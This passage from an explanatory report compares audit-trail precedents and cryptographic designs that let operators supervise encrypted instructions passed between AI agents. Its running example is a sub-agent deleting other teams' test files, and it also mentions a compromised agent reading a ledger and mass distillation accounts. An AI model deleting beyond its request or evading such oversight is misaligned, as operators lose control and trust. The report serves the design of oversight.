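This design avoids one of the problems with passing a full delegation chain from agent to agent. In the example, the exchange doesn't need to know about broker A. Each firm needs to identify only its immediate neighbours, because the central database assembles the chain afterwards. AI companies could use the same method to record hand-offs without showing each other how a job is organised, but they would need a central body they all trusted.

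Regulators used to combine data from separate systems, which was slow and error-prone. Some of the systems had no fields in common, so staff had to match records by hand. Electronic blue sheets, an older system that regulators still use, cover only completed trades, so regulators can't use them to detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before anyone can accept them. A delegation record that contained only finished results would similarly omit an instruction that an orchestrator sent and then withdrew.

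The full record has helped to find wrongdoing. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a $47 million case from 2022. The SEC accused a trader of repeatedly buying or selling just before a large investment firm placed its orders. According to the SEC, its staff used the CAT to uncover the trades and work out how the trader profited. The database could show the suspicious timing, but it does not record phone calls, so evidence of a tip passed by phone had to come from elsewhere.

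Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the database, and only for regulatory work. Broker B can't look up broker A's other orders. Regulators can therefore collect commercially sensitive records from competing firms without revealing one firm's records to another.

The CAT has been expensive and slow to build. The SEC ordered it in 2012, and it wasn't fully operational until July 2024. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year and process 14.6 trillion records. By 2024 it was handling 154 trillion events, and the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. That is about $1.60 per million events, though a trading order is much shorter than an agent's instruction with its context. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

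Much of the dispute has been about who pays for the system and who controls it. Brokers share the cost with the exchanges but have no vote on how it works. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data as they do now, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

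### How closely the clocks must agree

When firms keep separate logs, a reviewer can put events in order only if the firms' clocks agree. The SEC's November proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and clocks used only for manual orders within one second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for three years.

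The EU's 2018 rules were much stricter for firms engaged in high-frequency trading, allowing an error of 100 microseconds, which is 500 times smaller. The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice.

If every clock is within δ of the true time, a reviewer can be sure which of two events came first only when their recorded times differ by more than 2δ, because one clock might be fast by δ and the other slow by δ. Under the American limit, the gap has to exceed 100 milliseconds. Suppose the developer's computer records the cancellation of the login job at 10:08:00.00 and the file service records the deletion at 10:08:00.06. The gap is only 60 milliseconds, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the times whether the sub-agent still had permission.

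Fifty milliseconds is enough for most hand-offs, since a model takes at least a second to write a typical response. Tool calls can be much faster, so a reviewer should rely on the links between parent and child steps for these.

### Taking customers' names out of the record

The SEC wanted the CAT to include customers' personal details, stored separately from their orders. It later decided that collecting them was too risky. In 2020 it stopped requiring individuals' social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (February 2025) extended this to the names, addresses and birth years of individuals with US social security or taxpayer numbers. In January 2026 the SEC extended the exemption to all customers, including companies, and ordered the deletion of the details already in the database.

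Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The broker converts the customer's social security number into a code and sends only the code.
2. A separate part of the CAT converts that code into a second one, which the broker never sees.
3. The database attaches the second code to all of the customer's orders.
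4. A regulator who needs the person's name finds the account's identifier in the database and asks the broker.

The last step takes time, but it leaves the name with a company that already has it. An operator could handle its employees' names the same way. Names are harder to keep out of instruction text. An order has fixed fields, so the SEC could remove the ones for names and addresses, but a customer's name could appear anywhere in an orchestrator's instruction.

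The decision also suggests that access controls are not always enough. The SEC already restricted who could see the personal details but still concluded that, for many customers, the benefit of storing them centrally no longer justified the risk of a breach.

### The fight over trading firms' source code

The closest parallel to the dispute over orchestration comes from the futures markets. In December 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed rules for automated trading called Regulation AT. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, the rules would have required firms to keep the source code of their trading programs and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

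Trading firms consider their code one of their most valuable secrets, because anyone who has it can copy their strategy or trade against it. The CFTC's first proposal drew 54 comment letters, and 19 more followed a public meeting, all of them expressing concern. The agency changed the source-code provisions, among others, in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), but the objections continued.

The CFTC dropped the whole plan in a 3-2 vote in June 2020. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it ruled out forcing firms to reveal source code or other intellectual property without a subpoena. Heath Tarbert, then its chairman, called the source-code demand the most problematic part of the plan. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, described it as a "likely unconstitutional" overreach, according to the futures industry group FIA. The plan was also defeated because it required more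 firms to register and because it listed detailed risk controls, which Tarbert thought would soon be out of date.

A provider could cite this as evidence that regulators should leave proprietary orchestration alone. Like the trade-secret argument, that argument is more convincing for standing prompts than for individual instructions. An instruction is closer to a trading order, because one party sends it to another to have something done, and brokers have to report their orders. Many orders together can also reveal a trading strategy, but the SEC still collects them and restricts who can read them.

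The two disputes also differ because the CFTC wanted access to secrets that trading firms could already read, whereas with encrypted hand-offs the operator itself is asking for access. And the CFTC kept the power to subpoena source code when investigating a particular case. A subpoena only helps if someone has kept the material, so a provider relying on this precedent should at least keep the text of hand-offs for a reasonable time.

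### Changed results and opened files

Drug makers must keep reliable records of how they test and produce medicines. If they keep these electronically, they must follow Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Part 11 requires the computer to record automatically when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. If a technician changes a tablet's measured purity from 97.1% to 99.2%, the first figure must remain visible, and the company must keep the history of the change for at least as long as the result. FDA inspectors may read and copy this history.

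Part 11 also requires each electronic signature to belong to one person, and the record to show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Recording the signature's meaning would be useful for agents too. When a developer clicks "approve" on a sub-agent's request, the log should show whether the developer was approving one deletion, a type of command or the whole plan.

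Companies complained that Part 11 was expensive to follow, especially for older computers. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would interpret the rules narrowly and generally not enforce their specific audit-trail requirements, although drug makers still had to meet the record-keeping rules in other laws. It advised them to decide where they needed an audit trail based on the risk to product quality and safety. An operator could similarly keep more detail about a hand-off that lets an agent delete data than about one that only lets it read.

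Part 11 requires audit trails to record changes to data, but not to connect them into a chain of delegation. If a manager tells the technician to alter the result, the audit trail names the technician but doesn't have to include the manager's instruction. A log that names only the third login sub-agent has the same gap.

Hospitals also need to know who has read a record. In the United States, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires them to log activity in systems that hold patients' electronic data and to review those logs. It also requires a way to reach the data in an emergency. Many hospitals use a method called "break the glass":

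1. A doctor tries to open the file of a patient who isn't under their care.
2. The system warns the doctor that access is restricted and asks for a reason.
3. The doctor gives one, such as "unconscious in the emergency department", and the file opens at once.
4. The system records the doctor's name, the patient, the time and the reason.
5. The hospital's privacy staff check afterwards whether the reason was genuine.

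Break-the-glass access works well when a delay could do more harm than a wrongly opened file. A supervisor of AI agents may have a similar need. If a sub-agent is about to delete files, the supervisor could open a restricted instruction immediately and explain why later. Someone has to review those explanations, though. If staff break the glass hundreds of times a day because their normal permissions are too narrow, nobody can check every case, and staff get used to clicking through the warning.

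The comparison fails on one technical point. A hospital's system can always display the file, and the doctor is allowed to override the rule restricting access. A Codex user can't override encryption, so emergency access would have to come from OpenAI's servers within seconds.

### Signed steps in building software

Usually, one person writes a program's code, an automated service tests it, and another service packages it for users. An attacker who compromises any of these steps can add malicious code. The open-source system in-toto lets users check that the right people and services performed the right steps.

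The project's owner signs a plan, called a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a statement listing the command they ran and the fingerprints of the files they started with and produced. Before installing the program, a user's computer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints. If the code that was tested and the code that the packaging service started with have different fingerprints, someone changed the code between those two steps.

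With in-toto, a person responsible for one step can also divide it into smaller ones by signing a further layout. This hierarchical delegation produces a tree of signed statements much like the one a delegation record needs. Unlike W3C's PROV, which can describe almost any history, in-toto gives the user's computer a definite plan to check the history against.

A related set of guidelines, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades how far users can trust such statements about a build. In the version published in 2023, the first level requires only a record of how the software was built. At the second, a hosted build service must produce and sign the record. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that a compromised build can't sign a false record. The same rule makes sense for agents. The harness should sign the record of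 a hand-off, and neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agent should be able to use its key.

Companies can use these methods without publishing their source code, because the statements contain fingerprints of the files rather than the files themselves. The tools are free, so companies mostly pay for the time engineers spend setting them up and looking after the keys.

Fingerprints are more useful for software than for instructions. A build normally follows the same steps every time, so its owner can write the layout in advance. An orchestrator makes a new plan for each job, and a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the plan was good.

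### The precedents compared

| | Aircraft recorders | Consolidated Audit Trail | Drug records (Part 11) | Patient access logs | in-toto and SLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they record | Measurements, cockpit sound | Every event in an order's life | Entries and changes | Who opened which file | Who performed each build step |
| How they link steps | Events on both recorders | Neighbouring firms' order numbers | History of each entry | User, patient and time | Matching fingerprints |
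| Who may read them | Investigators; the airline after the recorder's return | Authorised regulatory staff | The company and FDA inspectors | The hospital's reviewers and regulators | Anyone the publisher allows |
| How they protect secrets | No public audio, relevant transcript only | Restricted access, codes for customers | Restricted access | Restricted access, with an emergency route | Fingerprints in place of files |
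| Cost | Up to $5,209 extra per new aircraft | About $156 million in 2026 | High for older computers | Mostly staff time for reviews | Mostly engineers' time |
| Main difference from AI agents | Secrecy protects pilots' openness | Orders have fixed fields | No chain of delegation | The hospital can always read the file | The plan exists in advance |

In most of these systems, someone other than the person doing the work controls the recording. Pilots can't edit the voice recording, and a technician can't switch off the history of a test result. The CAT relies on reports from the firms themselves, but if a broker leaves out an order, the firm on the other side is likely to contradict its report.

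These industries also tend to protect secrets by limiting who can read a record and how they can use it, and they leave out sensitive details when a code or fingerprint is enough. They differ on whether outsiders should have access. None normally makes the equipment supplier the only party that can read the records.

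## Letting some people read the record and not others

A provider worried about copying can still let some people read its hand-offs. In the login case, the developer needs one instruction, an auditor might need a few dozen, and a competitor training a model would want as many as it could get. Several designs try to use this difference. They vary in whom the reader has to trust and in whether the reader gets the text in time to stop a sub-agent.

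### A readable copy for the operator

Remizov's proposal is the simplest design. The sub-agent receives its task as ciphertext, and Codex saves a readable copy for the operator. The developer could have read "Clean up the integration tests" before the deletion at 10:09, and an investigator could still read it months later.

The operator has to trust the provider to make the copy match the ciphertext. Deliberate deception seems unlikely, but a bug could cause a mismatch, and so could a filter that shortens the copy or removes details. The provider could avoid the problem by sending a separate key for each message instead of a copy. The harness would then decrypt the same ciphertext it passes to the sub-agent.

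A readable copy is also exposed to the agents. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* describes the copy as part of Codex's local history, which is stored on the computer where sub-agents run commands. In Alzahrani and Alaskar's tests, a compromised agent could read the original Connexin ledger. The harness should therefore store the copies where the agents can't open them.

This design does nothing to stop a copier with an ordinary account, who would receive every instruction from its own jobs.

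### Committing to an instruction

Suppose the provider won't show instructions during a run but agrees to reveal one if there is a dispute. The developer then needs to know that the provider hasn't improved the wording in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible:

c = H(r, m)

Here m is the instruction, r is a random value of 32 bytes, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. In the login job it would work like this:

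1. At 10:04, the orchestrator's model writes m, "Clean up the integration tests so that they match the new login code."
2. The provider's server picks r, calculates c and sends c to the developer's harness. It keeps r and m.
3. The harness stores c in the log.
4. Two weeks later, the developer asks for the instruction, and the provider sends r and m.
5. The developer calculates H(r, m) and checks that the result equals the stored c.

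To show a more careful instruction, m′, the provider would need a value r′ for which H(r′, m′) is also c, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Cryptographers call this property binding. A commitment should also be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) formally defines both.

The random value r hides the instruction. Without it, c would be an ordinary hash, which someone who stole the log could match by guessing, as with the customer number earlier. Instructions to coding agents are no harder to guess, because 20 verbs, 500 names of program parts and 100 common endings make only a million sentences. With r included, the thief would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. The random value also prevents two identical instructions from producing the same c.

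The provider should choose a new r for each hand-off. It can then reveal the third sub-agent's instruction without making the other two easier to guess. With the keyed fingerprints described earlier, one key covers many texts, so revealing the key to prove one text exposes the rest to guessing.

The length of r also has to be fixed. If the software joins r and m and r can be any length, a provider that committed to "Do not delete shared tests" could later claim that "Do not " was the end of r and that the instruction was "delete shared tests".

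Kühlewind and Birkholz want future standards to let a shared log hold only a hash of a conversation, while the operator keeps control of the text. An operator that does this should log a commitment instead of a plain hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even an entry with only a hash reveals that an interaction took place, and when.

A commitment can't force anyone to reveal the text. If the provider deletes r and m, the developer can't use the remaining 32 bytes to prove anything about the instruction. A contract could require the provider to keep both for a set period and treat a failure to produce them as the provider's fault.

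### Why stored ciphertext is not a commitment

Codex users already have the ciphertext of each instruction, but this does not necessarily prove what the instruction said. Some common encryption methods let a sender prepare one ciphertext that decrypts to two different messages under two different keys. Researchers found a practical example in encrypted messaging.

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company that carries the messages can't read them. If a user reports abuse, the company needs to know that the sender really wrote the reported words. Message franking solves this in four steps:

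1. The sender's app includes a commitment to the message.
2. The company, which sees the commitment but not the message, marks it with a code that only the company can produce.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and rejects it if it doesn't match the commitment.
4. To report the message, the recipient reveals the text and the random value, and the company checks them against the commitment and its own code.

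*Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation in encrypted systems, explains that the company learns nothing until a participant chooses to reveal a message.

Facebook used this method for text, but for images and videos it used AES-GCM, a faster and widely used form of encryption. In *Fast Message Franking*, Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed how to exploit the difference by creating a single ciphertext that decrypted to an abusive image with one key and a harmless image with another. The attacker sent it twice, once with each key. Facebook's reporting system treated the two attachments as duplicates and kept only the harmless one, so the recipient saw the abusive image but couldn't report it. Facebook fixed the flaw and paid the researchers a reward.

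A provider could in theory prepare a hand-off that decrypts to either a careless instruction or a careful one. It would have to plan this before sending the ciphertext, and this is much harder with a short sentence than with an image file, which can contain data that viewers ignore. A more practical problem is that the developer can't check any decryption without the key. If the provider uses one key for many messages, it can't release that key without exposing the others, so the developer has to trust the provider's decryption. A commitment for each hand-off avoids both problems with little extra computation. The fastest method that Dodis and colleagues propose encrypts a message and commits to it with a single SHA-256 computation.

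Franking gives weaker protection in Codex than in a chat. In a chat, the recipient's app checks the commitment for the person who may later need the evidence. In Codex, the recipient is a model on OpenAI's servers, so the same company would make the commitment and check it. The developer could detect OpenAI changing its account of the instruction afterwards, but couldn't detect it delivering one text and committing to another. The check is more useful when the two agents come from different providers, as in the bank example, because provider B sees the readable instruction and can reject one that doesn't match provider A's commitment.

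A provider could also reveal one genuine instruction and leave out a later correction. Namavari and Ristenpart address the same problem in chats, where an omitted message can make a reply look like mockery. In their design, the company running the chat counts the messages each person sends and receives, and issues a receipt with the current counts for every event. Someone can then report any part of a conversation, and the receipts show the order of the messages and how many are missing. A group of n people needs 2n counters, so an orchestrator with three sub-agents would need eight. Codex's local harness could keep these counts itself, since every encrypted message passes through it.

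An outside reader, such as a regulator or a court, may need stronger evidence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation in encrypted messaging, notes that only those who hold the company's key can verify a franked message. For outside readers, the provider should add to c a digital signature that anyone can check.

### Keys for chosen readers

An operator may want its security team and an outside auditor, but not every employee with access to the logs, to be able to read instructions. The software can encrypt each instruction with a new message key, then encrypt a copy of that key for each authorised reader. The auditor uses a private key to decrypt the message key, then uses the message key to decrypt the text. To add a reader later, someone who already has access encrypts the message key for the new reader, and the stored text doesn't change. Removing a reader is less effective, because that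 person may have saved the text.

If the provider encrypts the copy in this way before sending it, someone who steals the developer's log gets only ciphertext. The operator still has to trust the provider to encrypt the right text and its own staff not to lose their keys. A supervisor needs a key at hand to read instructions during a run, so a company that keeps its only key offline for safety can read them only afterwards.

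Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest also encrypting the identifiers that link a job's steps, so that only specific auditors can read them. An outside service could then pass an identifier along without being able to follow the user's activity from one service to another.

Customer-held keys protect records from thieves and curious staff, and they let a provider store records it can't read. They don't prevent copying by the customer, who holds the keys.

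### Text held in escrow

In escrow, someone keeps the readable text and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software vendors do this with source code. An independent firm holds a copy and gives it to customers if the vendor goes out of business. For hand-offs, the holder could release the text when an operator reports a failure and names the hand-off it needs, or when a regulator orders it.

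The provider is the cheapest keeper because it already has the text, but it also has a reason to lose an embarrassing instruction. An independent keeper has less reason to do so, though its store of many companies' instructions would attract thieves. The provider can reduce this risk by splitting the decryption key k into two parts. It picks a random k₁ and calculates

k₂ = k ⊕ k₁

where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. If k is 1011 and k₁ is 0110, then k₂ is 1101. Combining the two parts with ⊕ gives 1011 again, but either part alone reveals nothing about k. If the provider keeps only k₁ and the escrow agent keeps only k₂, neither can read the stored text without the other. The drawback is that either can also block an investigation, so the parties might prefer to divide the key among three keepers in such a way that any two can rebuild it.

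With a commitment in the log, a reviewer can check that the released text matches what the provider committed to. A copier gets only what the keeper releases, which should be very little. The login developer would need at most three instructions, one for each sub-agent, plus any follow-ups.

Escrow is mainly useful after an incident, since someone has to decide whether the conditions for access are met. Emergency access like that in hospitals would be faster, but a supervisor who has seen only ciphertext may not realise there is an emergency.

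### Review inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a computer designed to keep data and programs hidden even from the computer's owner. Meta uses TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), these TEEs run on AMD and Nvidia chips and are designed to prevent the server's operating system and Meta's administrators from accessing messages.

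For a hand-off, the provider and operator would first agree on a review program. The provider would then send r and m into the TEE, where the program would check them against the commitment in the operator's log and compare the instruction with the developer's request. The TEE would output only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the instruction allowed the sub-agent to delete files. The harness could wait for this answer before starting the sub-agent, so the design can be used during a run.

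The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, says such a system needs three properties at once: data must not leave the machine, the machine must run exactly the expected software, and the user must get mathematical proof of this, called attestation. The main fear with private messages is that the company will read them, but with hand-offs the provider has already seen the text, so the operator cares most about the last two properties. Without them, the provider could run a more lenient program and report that every instruction was fine.

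These properties are hard to achieve in practice. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes several flaws that compromised the privacy of Meta's system, all of which Meta fixed. Trail of Bits warns that any input the attestation doesn't cover can become a weakness. In a hand-off review, a setting outside the attestation might change the question without the operator noticing.

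Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, doubt that trusted execution environments (TEEs) resolve the conflict, and researchers writing in Tech Policy Press found that TEEs fall short of the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. This objection is serious for private messages but weaker for delegation records, because without TEEs, often only the provider can examine the instruction. Computing directly on encrypted data would give stronger protection, but NYU DETAIL's *AI Assistants* describes it as far too computationally demanding for AI models.

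A reviewer who may ask any question can reconstruct the text from the answers. "Clean up the integration tests" has 30 characters, or 240 bits in ordinary encoding, so 240 yes-or-no questions about single bits would reveal all of it. The program should therefore accept only a short list of questions, although a reviewer may then miss an unexpected fault. A developer who learned that the instruction allowed deletion still wouldn't know that it left out the payments team's note, unless someone had thought to include a question about it.

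### Proving that an instruction met a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The provider could publish c and prove this statement:

"I know r and m such that H(r, m) = c, and m satisfies rule R."

The operator's software checks the proof against the stored c, which reveals only that the instruction satisfied the rule. Even a million of these proofs would give a copier almost nothing to train on. The operator doesn't have to trust the provider to apply the rule honestly, as long as the proof system is sound.

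How useful the proof is depends on the rule. An operator worried about deletions might forbid the word "delete" in the instruction, but "Clean up the integration tests" would pass. A better rule would require every instruction to include the sentence "Keep any file that other teams use". The provider couldn't have proved that for the third sub-agent's instruction, so the harness could have refused to start that sub-agent.

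Checking either rule only requires comparing text. Deciding whether an instruction stays within the developer's request requires judgement, probably from a language model. Proving that a large model gave a certain answer takes far more computation than running the model. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore best for fixed requirements, such as a spending limit or a sentence the instruction must contain. They would rarely help an investigator, who usually doesn't know in advance which rule the instruction should have met. As with any commitment, the operator also needs some assurance that the sub-agent received the same m.

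### Does an audit copy defeat the encryption?

*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* argues that encrypted delivery and auditing by the operator are "not mutually exclusive". Vaughan writes that Remizov's proposal would preserve "whatever IP protection OpenAI seeks". Encrypted delivery and auditing are technically compatible, because Remizov's modified version of Codex can do both at once. Whether the operator's copy defeats the purpose of the encryption depends on what that purpose is, and The Decoder could only suggest two possibilities.

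OpenAI could avoid storing readable text on its servers and still give developers a readable copy of each instruction. The servers have the readable instruction when the model writes it, so they can send a copy to the developer with the model's other output and then delete their own. The only lasting copy would be on the developer's computer.

Encrypting the text sent to a sub-agent does not prevent distillation if the customer's log contains the same text in readable form, because someone trying to copy the model can be a customer. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February were customer accounts, so all of them would have received the readable copy.

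Supporters of the audit copy can reply that a provider could supply readable instructions only to organisations whose identity it has checked. Providers already make some checks of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic introduced stronger verification for high-risk accounts, including educational and research ones. A copier could still set up a front company or buy logs from a verified customer. Individual developers may also find it harder to qualify than large companies.

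Limits on how many hand-offs each account can read work well only when combined with identity checks. A limit of 100 a month per account would be enough to investigate many failures, but a copier with 24,000 accounts could still collect 2.4 million a month. If identity checks left the copier with 20 accounts, it would get 2,000 a month.

A contract that bans training is also more useful once the provider has verified who its customers are, because a verified company has assets and a reputation to lose.

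The last reply is that providers can detect bulk copying. Requests for audit text would add to the signals Anthropic already uses, because an investigator opens a few instructions after a failure, while a copier opens thousands from jobs that went well. This works only if operators request each text from the provider. If Codex automatically writes every copy to the local log, OpenAI can't tell who reads them.

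That creates a conflict between detection and live supervision, which needs the text before anyone knows something is wrong. A provider could compromise by sending the text automatically for risky hand-offs, such as those with a right to delete, and on request for the others. A copier could add a right to delete to all its jobs, so the monthly limit would have to cover automatic copies too. A busy operator would then need a higher limit, which the provider could grant after a closer check.

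These measures make each instruction harder to steal, though not impossible, and a copier can already generate artificial substitutes. If distillation is the concern, Remizov's proposal should therefore be amended so that verified organisations get readable copies, within limits, and everyone else gets a commitment to every instruction. An unverified developer could then at least hold the provider to its original text in a dispute.

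### The designs compared

| Design | Who outside the provider can read the text | Whom a reviewer must trust | What a reviewer can establish | What a copier could take | During the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable copy for every operator | Every operator, for its own jobs | The provider, to copy the text accurately | What the orchestrator asked for | Every instruction from its own jobs | Yes |
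| Keys held by the customer | Readers the customer chooses | The provider, to encrypt the right text; the customer, to protect its keys | What the orchestrator asked for | The same as above if it is the customer; nothing readable from a stolen log | Yes, if a key is at hand |
| Copies for verified organisations | Verified operators | The provider, to copy accurately and check identities fairly | What the orchestrator asked for | A limited number, through front companies or resold logs | Yes |
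| Escrow with a commitment | Investigators, once the conditions are met | The keeper, to preserve and release the text; the provider, to commit to the text it delivered | The wording the provider committed to | Only released instructions | Usually afterwards |
| Secure hardware with a commitment | Nobody | The chip makers and the review program's authors; the provider, to commit to the text it delivered | Answers to agreed questions | A little information with each answer | Yes |
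| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | The authors of the rule and the proof software; the provider, to commit to the text it delivered | Whether the text met a fixed rule | Almost nothing | Yes, for simple rules |
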